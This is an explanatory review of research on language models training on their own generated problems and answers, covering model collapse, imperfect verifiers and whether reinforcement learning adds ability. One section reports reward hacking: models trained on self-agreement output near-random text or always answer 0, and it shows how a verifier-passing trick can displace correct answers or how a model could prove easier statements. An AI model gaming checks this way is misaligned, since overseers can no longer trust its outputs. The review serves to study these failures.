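STaR and GRPO still need a supply of problems, and good ones are expensive. Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed this need in 2025 with Absolute Zero, in which a single model writes programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. For example, the model might have to work out what a short program outputs for a given input. Running the program gives the correct answer, so no person has to supply it.

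A model rewarded only for solving its own puzzles could write easy ones. Absolute Zero therefore also bases the reward for writing a puzzle on how often the model fails to solve it. A puzzle that the model solves a quarter of the time gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets zero. This keeps the puzzles near the limit of what the model can solve, much as playing an equal opponent kept the games challenging for AlphaGo Zero. The "zero" refers only to the absence of human-written puzzles, because the model had already been pre-trained on human text.

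Running a program determines the correct answer only when the problem is about programs. R-Zero, a successor by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, instead has the model answer each of its own questions many times and treats the answer it gives most often as correct. This works for a wider range of questions, but the most common answer can be wrong.

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) also used no outside check. They gave two small Google models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, only the names of topics, such as "Abstract Algebra". Each model wrote a question on the topic and a worked solution. It then had to reach the same answer twice more without seeing the solution, once from the original question and once from a paraphrase. The researchers discarded questions that failed this check and those that the model, by its own judgment, already answered correctly on every attempt.

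A second copy of the model served as the teacher during training. The teacher received the question and the generated solution, while the student received only the question. As the student wrote its attempt, training moved its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student therefore had a target at every token, whereas GRPO would have given it one score for the whole attempt. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's, which kept a single bad batch from distorting the next targets.

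Training on its own questions raised Gemma 4 E2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 37.5% to 47.7% when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning. The same method with human-written questions and solutions raised it to 49.6%, so the model's own questions were nearly as useful. But before this training, the model already scored 69.9% when it could reason first, and training raised that only to 71.1%. On MMLU, therefore, training mainly improved the answers the model gave without reasoning, which were still much worse than those it could already reach by reasoning. Training helped the model's reasoning more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where E2B's score rose from 72.7% to 80.9% and the larger E4B's rose from 84.4% to 93.0%.

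The method tolerated bad data surprisingly well. With the filters off and three-quarters of the candidate answers replaced by wrong ones, E2B scored 40.8% on MMLU. A model trained to imitate the same answers fell to 33.1%, below its starting score, because it was trained to reproduce wrong answers that the teacher could check against the rest of what it had learned. But the method scored about 40.8% even when the teacher saw no solutions, so the wrong answers had removed most of the benefit of providing them.

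Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. E2B scored 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after twelve and after twenty. Sick and colleagues state that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge". The filter checks whether the model's answers agree with each other, so an error the model makes consistently gets through. Sick and colleagues also chose the topics by hand and tested only small models.

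Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, had models write small simulators of cause and effect, so that answers to questions about them could be checked exactly. A simulator is a program in which each variable depends on hidden inputs and on some of the other variables. In a simple one, an alarm might ring if there is smoke or if somebody presses a button. An intervention question asks what happens if we set one of the variables ourselves. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in an actual case if a variable had been different. For example, if the alarm rang after somebody pressed the button in a room without smoke, would it have rung if nobody had pressed it? Running the altered program gives the answer. The real simulators mostly used nonsense variable names, so that the model had to work from the program rather than from general knowledge.

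Models often failed to write a large simulator in one attempt. When the researchers asked for 20 connected variables, GPT-5 succeeded in 50 of 100 trials and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, in only 5. Adding one variable at a time and checking after each step was more reliable. A model can therefore build larger problems than it could write in one attempt, which matters if its problems are to get harder as it improves.

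In the test of self-improvement, Qwen2.5-7B wrote simulators, answered questions about them, and trained on the answers that matched the simulators' own. It started with simulators that had two variables and worked up to eight. The researchers then tested it on new simulators written by GPT-5, which had one to ten variables.

| Who wrote the training simulators | Counterfactual questions right | Intervention questions right |
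|---|---|---|
| No training | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 35% |

These are averages over the ten sizes. Simulators written by GPT-5, a far stronger model, were hardly more useful than the model's own, probably because the answers came from running the programs in both cases. The gains were modest, and large simulators remained very hard. With ten variables, accuracy on counterfactual questions rose from 3% to 8%.

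Astorga and colleagues call this "one-step bootstrapping" and say that it isn't evidence of unlimited improvement. A model can train only on the kinds of simulator it can write, and a weak model may write programs that all run correctly but closely resemble one another. The researchers expect improvement to stop once new simulators no longer require new kinds of reasoning. Both 2026 experiments show that a model can improve itself, but the models were small and weak, so the results are little evidence about whether a model can surpass experts.

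### Whether a model can learn anything new from itself

One objection to all these methods comes from information theory. Suppose X is the state of the world, Y is the text a model trains on, and Z is whatever the model then writes. If Z depends on X only through Y, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the theorem, nothing the model writes can contain more information about the world than its training text did. Training the model on its own writing would therefore seem pointless.

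The objection is right for facts about the world. Suppose a town holds an election after the training text ends, and the text contains no evidence about which of two candidates will win. The result is one bit of information that the model doesn't have. Even if the model wrote a million articles about the election and trained on them all, it would still have only an even chance of naming the winner.

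But mutual information does not measure the work needed to draw a conclusion. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so finding 89 and 97 adds zero bits by this measure, even though it may take effort. The same is true of a theorem that follows from known axioms, or of the best move in a Go position. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, which determine perfect play. It improved by computing consequences of the rules and storing some of the results in its network.

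Sometimes a model can do a computation in the easy direction and train on the hard one. For example, it can multiply primes to write correct lines for Yudkowsky's imagined web page without factoring anything. *CauSim* uses a similar difference in difficulty: running a program is easier than predicting what it will do without running it. But correct examples don't guarantee that a model can learn the hard direction, and training on a long list of multiplied primes probably wouldn't be enough to teach a language model to break modern encryption.

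The information a verifier adds depends on the source of its verdict. A proof checker adds the result of a computation. A laboratory test adds information about the world because its outcome depends on something outside the model and its training text, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds. A model that checks its answers by voting among them adds only more of its own computation, which can remove scattered mistakes but can't supply a fact the model lacks.

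A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easy to predict. Even when verdicts are always correct, each carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to about 0.72 bits at a 20% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%. Learning from verdicts alone is therefore slow on problems that the model almost always fails.

### When checking is easier than generating

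The loop needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and for many problems checking an answer is easier than finding one. A person can check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, while filling in the grid may take a long search. For other problems, checking is as hard as answering. A model without a reference book can check a claim that a particular author was born in Lyon only if it has already learned the author's birthplace, in which case it could have given the right answer itself.

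Yuda Song and colleagues made this idea measurable in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They had models grade their own outputs, and defined the generation-verification gap as the difference in quality between the outputs the grading favoured and all the outputs. If 20% of a model's answers are right, and 30% of those it approves are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. A gap of zero means the model's grading gives it nothing to learn from.

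In their experiments, models with more pre-training tended to have a larger gap relative to the room they had left for improvement. There was little or no gap on questions that tested factual recall. Self-improvement usually stopped producing gains after two or three rounds. Better models may therefore be better at improving themselves, but a model that relies only on its own judgement soon stops gaining from it. An outside verifier can keep the gap open for longer, because its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

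### What an imperfect verifier lets through

Few verifiers are perfect. A set of software tests can miss a bug, and a model grading an essay can be taken in by confident writing. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, which sounds accurate. The share of right answers among those it keeps depends heavily on how good the model already is. For 100,000 attempts, the results would be:

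| Attempts that are right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

If p is the share of attempts that are right, the share of kept answers that are right is:

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that it is right increase by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. At a success rate of 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to almost 5:1. At 1%, they rise from 1:99 to only about 1:5, so most of the training data is wrong even after checking.

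The damage comes from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the model answers correctly 1% of the time, a verifier that never rejected a right answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are right only from 16% to 17%. If the verifier instead accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, that share would rise to 91%. Developers value proof checkers so highly because a correct checker accepts practically no invalid proofs, however rarely the model finds a valid one.

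Checking every answer twice would also help, but only if the two checks made different mistakes. If their errors were independent and the model's success rate were 1%, a second check would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 16% to about 78%. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, it will pass all 4,950 of them again. Training on those answers would also teach the model to produce more of them, so the next round could contain even more mistakes that the verifier can't catch.

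Even a perfect verifier can't help if the model never produces a right answer to keep. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it needs a million attempts on average to get a single good example. Training on easier problems first gives it a better chance. Astorga and colleagues found that, for the same total number of questions, a model with 3 billion weights did better when trained on progressively larger simulators than when trained only on the largest. In mathematics, a model might prove a series of smaller results that together make up a proof it could not have found in one attempt. However, a difficult problem may not divide into steps that the model can solve.

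Without a reliable check, developers don't know which row of the table applies. They can estimate a grader's error rate on questions with agreed answers, but the rate may be much higher on questions that experts dispute. Yang and colleagues point out that human feedback may become less informative as models reach the level of the people judging them. If a judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, selection leaves the odds that an answer is right unchanged, and the model learns nothing from the selection about which answers are right.

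Self-generated data should therefore improve models most in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers. It should help less with historical interpretation or political strategy, where experts may never agree on which answer is right. In medicine, answers can often be checked reliably, but doing so can take a clinical trial lasting several years. A model could propose thousands of treatments in that time, but training it on the outcomes would still have to wait for the patients' results.

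## How training on self-generated data fails

A model that trains on its own output can get worse. Over repeated rounds, it may lose the rarer parts of what it learned from human text, grow more confident in its mistakes, or learn to pass a check without doing the task. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Model collapse

The best-known failure is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then generated the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

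The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models, trained only on generated text, predicted real articles less well, though they still learned part of the task. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the real data into every round, predictions worsened only slightly, but those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

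Later models generated more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth model in the chain wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

Shumailov and colleagues identify sampling error as the main cause. Suppose a word appears once in a million words of training text, and a model learns its frequency exactly. The word has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the next million words the model writes. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the frequencies in that text will never use the word, and neither will its successors. A word that appears ten times per million has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of vanishing in one round. Rare things therefore disappear first, and little of the original variety is left in the late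 stage of collapse.

### Calculating the loss of variety

The simplest case to calculate is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its variance, σ², measures how spread out it is. In each round, we draw n samples from the current curve, fit a new curve to them, and throw everything else away. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the curve that makes the samples most probable. The new curve's mean is the average of the samples, x̄, and its variance is their average squared distance from x̄:

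σ̂² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If μ is the mean of the old curve, the sum can be rewritten as:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right is nσ² on average. The average of n samples varies around μ with variance σ²/n, so the last term is σ² on average. That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives the expected variance of the new curve:

E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

The variance shrinks because the samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. If each round draws n samples, it multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so (1 − 1/n)ᵏ of the variance is left after k rounds. With n = 100, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With n = 10,000, 99% is left after 100 rounds.

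Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the variance, and such losses add up. With n = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the variance grew keep the average at 100%.

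According to Suresh and colleagues, collapse takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round's training set, so it could be very slow for a model that fits a huge dataset well. But real networks also make errors that more samples don't remove, because their size is limited and their training is imperfect.

### Keeping the earlier data

These calculations assume that each round's data replaces everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the earlier data. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, a newly trained model wrote a set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model's loss on the original kind of story rose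 from round to round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell in every model they tried.

The models that kept the old stories also had more training data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained other models on equally large sets containing only new synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simpler system, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output, shows why. Every round adds some random error. If the new data replaces the old, each model inherits all the earlier errors in full, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its error moves the fitted line only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 +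 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Measured in multiples of the first model's error, the results are approximately:

| Rounds | New data replaces old | Only new data, but more each round | New data added to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Keeping the data stops the error from growing without limit, but the hundredth model is still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also finds that with too much accumulated synthetic data, the final model can do worse than one trained only on real data. Nothing in this process selects the better outputs, so there is no reason to expect the models to improve.

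### How much synthetic data is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems much more pessimistic. In their theory, making even 1% of the training data synthetic can stop larger training sets from improving a model, because more data averages out random errors but not a consistent difference between synthetic and real data. Suppose a share p of the examples follows a line whose slope is wrong by δ. Even with unlimited data in the same proportions, the fitted slope is still wrong by pδ, which gives a squared error proportional to p²δ².

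That error can be small, though. If 1% of the data is synthetic, p² is 0.0001, so the remaining error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. Better synthetic data would lower it further, because δ would be smaller. The two results can both be right, because Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" for an error floor that more data can't lower, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that keeps growing.

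In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. By several of these definitions, the OPT-125m experiment did not show collapse, because perplexity rose, fell somewhat and then levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on deleting all earlier data, which leading developers have no reason to do. They do take the disappearance of rare material seriously, because a model can get worse at unusual cases while its average loss still looks good.

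In the largest practical test in this debate, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. When the supply of data was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss as models trained on web text alone, with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training only on web text, but it showed no sign of collapse.

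Textbook-style material written by a model from keywords or outlines was riskier than rephrased text. Models trained on it alone had a notably higher loss, and mixtures containing it showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps the content of a human document, while a generated textbook depends much more on what the generating model has learned. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic data, so their results don't show what would happen over many rounds.

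Recent theory helps to specify when models can train repeatedly on generated data without collapsing. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain statistical assumptions and with enough samples. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in a network of models that train on one another's output, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are tied to stable data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding a small, fixed share of human data may not be enough, and leaves open how much is needed.

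Developers can therefore avoid the severe forms of collapse by keeping human text, adding more of it and limiting poor synthetic text. But nobody has yet worked out how much human text a leading model needs, or how much rare knowledge it would lose if it had less.

### Reinforcing mistakes the model can't detect

Keeping human text in the training data doesn't help if the training loop rewards wrong answers. Without a verifier, developers can reward whichever answer the model gives most often, as R-Zero does. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. Training rewards that wrong answer, so the model gives it more often and its lead grows. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or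 not the answer is right. The model's accuracy on the problem therefore falls from 40% towards zero, though it would rise from 45% towards 100% if the two figures were swapped.

This explains why such training can work well at first. Suppose a model's average accuracy is 50%, but its most common answer is right on 60% of the problems. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy to 60%. After that, its votes are unanimous, so more training on them can't improve its accuracy on those problems, and it gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 40%.

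In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran a longer test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The model made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for every attempt that matched its most common answer. One of the training sets contained 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site. On tests with other competition problems, the model at first improved about as fast as a copy trained on the true answers. The self-rewarded model's accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the copy kept improving gradually. At its peak, the self-rewarded model reached 75% of the copy's final performance.

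The reward rose suddenly just as accuracy collapsed, so training seemed to be going better than ever if judged by the reward alone. Shafayat and colleagues could see the failure only because they also tested the model on problems with known answers. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a similar pattern in another model from the Qwen family. Agreement among the model's answers rose faster when it was trained with voting than when it was trained with true answers, but accuracy didn't keep up.

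Other ways for a model to reward itself have the same weakness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared voting with methods that reward a model for confidence in each token or in its whole answer. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and the method affected only when it fell. They show that all these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps only where the answers it is confident in tend to be correct. Models with better initial preferences took longer to collapse, so He and colleagues use the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, but it also limits how much the method can improve a model.

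The simplest remedy is to test the model regularly on a few problems with known answers and stop training when its accuracy peaks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also checks answers against those the model gives to a rephrased question. On three Qwen models, this kept accuracy stable, while plain voting made it fall sharply. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers, so they still reward consistent mistakes.

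### Learning to satisfy the checker

A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. After its accuracy collapsed, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained wrote almost random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every problem. These answers were useless, but they earned the reward because they matched each other.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an even clearer case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions and rewarded it for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. After 846 steps, the model's written reasoning reached the right amount of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, in one problem and the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in another. Its final answer to both was 0. All its attempts gave that answer, so they all received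 the full reward. Training had taught the model not to give answers that it could still work out.

Models can game outside verifiers too. A set of software tests tries only a limited number of inputs, so a program that simply returned stored answers for those inputs would pass without solving the general problem. The earlier example of an imperfect verifier assumed a fixed error rate, but training can change which wrong answers a model gives. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of ordinary wrong ones, but always passes one particular trick. At first, 20% of the model's attempts are right and only 0.1% use the trick. If its attempts after each round match the mixture that passed in the round before, the results are:

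| Rounds of training | Attempts that are right | Attempts that use the trick | Attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 3 | 99% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% | 95% |
| 100 | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

The loop works very well for the first few rounds. But the trick passes slightly more often than a right answer does, so it eventually replaces right answers, while the pass rate never falls. If a second check caught just one trick answer in ten, and rejected no right ones, the trick would pass 90% of the time, less often than a right answer, and would die out. Developers can therefore prevent some gaming with hidden tests or occasional human checks, as long as these don't miss the same tricks as the first verifier.

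Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they check only whether a proof establishes the statement they receive. If the model also translates the problem into formal language, it could produce a valid proof of an easier statement than the one people meant.

### Whether self-improvement always levels off

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that "current self-improvement consistently saturates", meaning that its gains soon level off. They offer a hypothesis based on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. They suggest that a language model would similarly need enough access to its own workings to simulate them and choose useful changes.

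Part of their evidence comes from models that revise their answers without outside feedback. In a method called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the gains stop after a few rewrites. Another study they cite found that revising this way often made a model's reasoning worse. Self-Refine changes only the answer, not the model's weights, so its limits are weak evidence about training. Their other main evidence is work on model collapse by Shumailov, Dohmatob and their colleagues, which mostly concerns training on unchecked outputs.

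None of this covers training with a reliable outside verifier. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, still depends on external benchmarks and criteria that people designed. This shows that the system isn't fully independent, but it doesn't show that its improvement levels off. The distinction matters because Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows an outside verifier.

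The claim is well supported for loops that rely on the model's own judgement. Every such method that He and colleagues tested improved the model at first and then made it worse, and Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their method only amplifies what a model already knows. The evidence is against the claim for loops with outside checks. Shafayat and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with true answers and the other with its own rewards. The first was still improving after the second had begun to decline. When rewards came from tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, He and colleagues also found preliminary signs of sustained improvement.

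These runs were too short to show that improvement can continue indefinitely. The copy's progress had already slowed, and it depended on a fixed set of problems with known answers. The saturation claim therefore gives good reason to doubt that a model can keep improving by its own judgement alone, but it doesn't show that a model with a reliable outside check must stop at or near human level.

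## Testing whether training added ability or made existing ability more reliable

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it produce more often the solutions it already produced occasionally. If it only ever does the second, a trained model can do only what was already possible after pre-training, and human text may again limit what the model can do. That limit need not be at human level, but more reinforcement learning would not raise it.

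To test whether training added ability or made existing ability more reliable, researchers compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. In this debate, they call the earlier version the base model, even if it has already had some fine-tuning.

### Success in one attempt and in many

A single attempt per problem can't settle the matter, because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail. Researchers therefore allow many attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success is:

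1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Model B solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 16% |
| 8 | 50% | 55% |
| 256 | 50% | 99.7% |

Model A is far better for a user who wants one answer, but Model B is better for a user who can check 256 answers and keep a right one. If B were the base model and A the trained version, training would have made the model more reliable on one problem but unable to solve the other.

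In practice p is unknown, and making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the right ones, c, and work out what share of all possible sets of k attempts contains at least one right answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Estimates made by counting sets this way are unbiased, meaning correct on average. Putting c/n = 0.25 into the simpler formula gives 44%, and its estimates are too low on average.

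### Why base models overtake their trained versions

The dispute took its present form when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after training. The paper tested LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, and included similar tests on programming and on problems that used pictures. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

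They also followed one 7-billion-weight model through training. On competition problems held out from the training set, its scores were:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training, when pass@256 barely fell. Later steps raised pass@1 only a little and lowered pass@256 by several points.

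On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For two of the AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. The results suggested that the base model would readily write such solutions itself. A model distilled from a stronger teacher beat its base model at every number of attempts (k). Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't extend what the base model can do, but that distillation can.

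Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that on problems the base model rarely solves, the model can stop producing correct solutions before training has sampled and rewarded them often enough. Holding the model close to its base version on these problems improved both pass@1 and success over many attempts, so the loss is not inevitable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a more pessimistic theoretical result for a model that selects from strategies shared across problems. Once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem, though average success over many attempts can still rise.

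### Problems the base model never solved

By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve. A fall in average pass@256 doesn't rule this out, because a model can start solving some problems while it stops solving a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, tracked individual problems and found this pattern. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved.

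Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already solve. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's solutions less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of only three problems, from 16 to 19 out of 30.

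Luck can also make a problem look newly solved. If a model tries a problem 256 times before training and 256 times after, and its true success rate hasn't changed, a single right answer is equally likely to come before or after training. One new success is therefore very weak evidence that the rate has changed. If there were five right answers, all five would come after training by chance only about 3% of the time.

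The same caution applies to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which tracked 3,795 training problems that a model had failed eight times in a row. The model solved about 65% of them later in training. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of failing it eight times in a row, so many of the 3,795 were probably within the model's ability from the start.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. Across five base models, it counted 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After three rounds of the paper's training method, the models solved 226 of these. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, each round began with the models studying a teacher's worked solutions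 to about 20 hard problems. The result shows that a little outside help can help models solve new problems, but it can't show how much reinforcement learning would have achieved without that help.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked 20 publicly released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each model has a limit on the length of its answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang therefore divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

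- finishing within the limit more often;
- being right more often when finished;
- "reach", which is success on problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

When responses were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. With enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often. Solving problems that were previously out of reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

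Of 144 physics problems that at first only a trained model had solved, five still counted as new successes after further attempts or a close reading of the answers. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, a model trained for 3,000 steps. Yang's strict definition leaves out problems that the base model never got right but sometimes failed to finish. Counting those as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. Physics also made up at most about 1% of the reinforcement learning data for most of the models whose developers published the mixture, so the physics results mainly test whether training in mathematics carries over to physics. New successes therefore seem real but rare in models of this size.

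### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which of a trained model's choices produce its gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, using GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

If training only made the base model favour its own best solutions more strongly, the researchers should have been able to get the same gain without training. They tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power, so a solution twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as likely to be chosen. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, power sampling raised pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. It made no real difference on the 2024 AIME problems. On the 2025 problems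 it reached 13.8%, but always taking the base model's most probable token gave 13.3%. Power sampling also produced more answers that got stuck in repetition, so a better sampler might recover more of the gain.

The researchers then used the two models together to write each solution. At each step, the program compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If they matched, it sampled the next token from the base model. If they differed, it used the trained model's most probable token. They differed at about 4% of tokens, and the procedure recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

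Every jointly written solution opened with "Alright", as the trained model's own solutions usually did. Further tests separated the effect of that word from the effect of later choices:

| How the solution was written | pass@1 on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, with the base model's first choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
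| Same start, with the trained model's first choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing one opening word from the trained model recovered about a third of the gain, which suggests that some of the apparent new ability is only a better way of starting. Borrowing later choices added more, but those were hard to imitate by rule. For example, the trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, often before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the borrowed choices were ordinary changes of wording.

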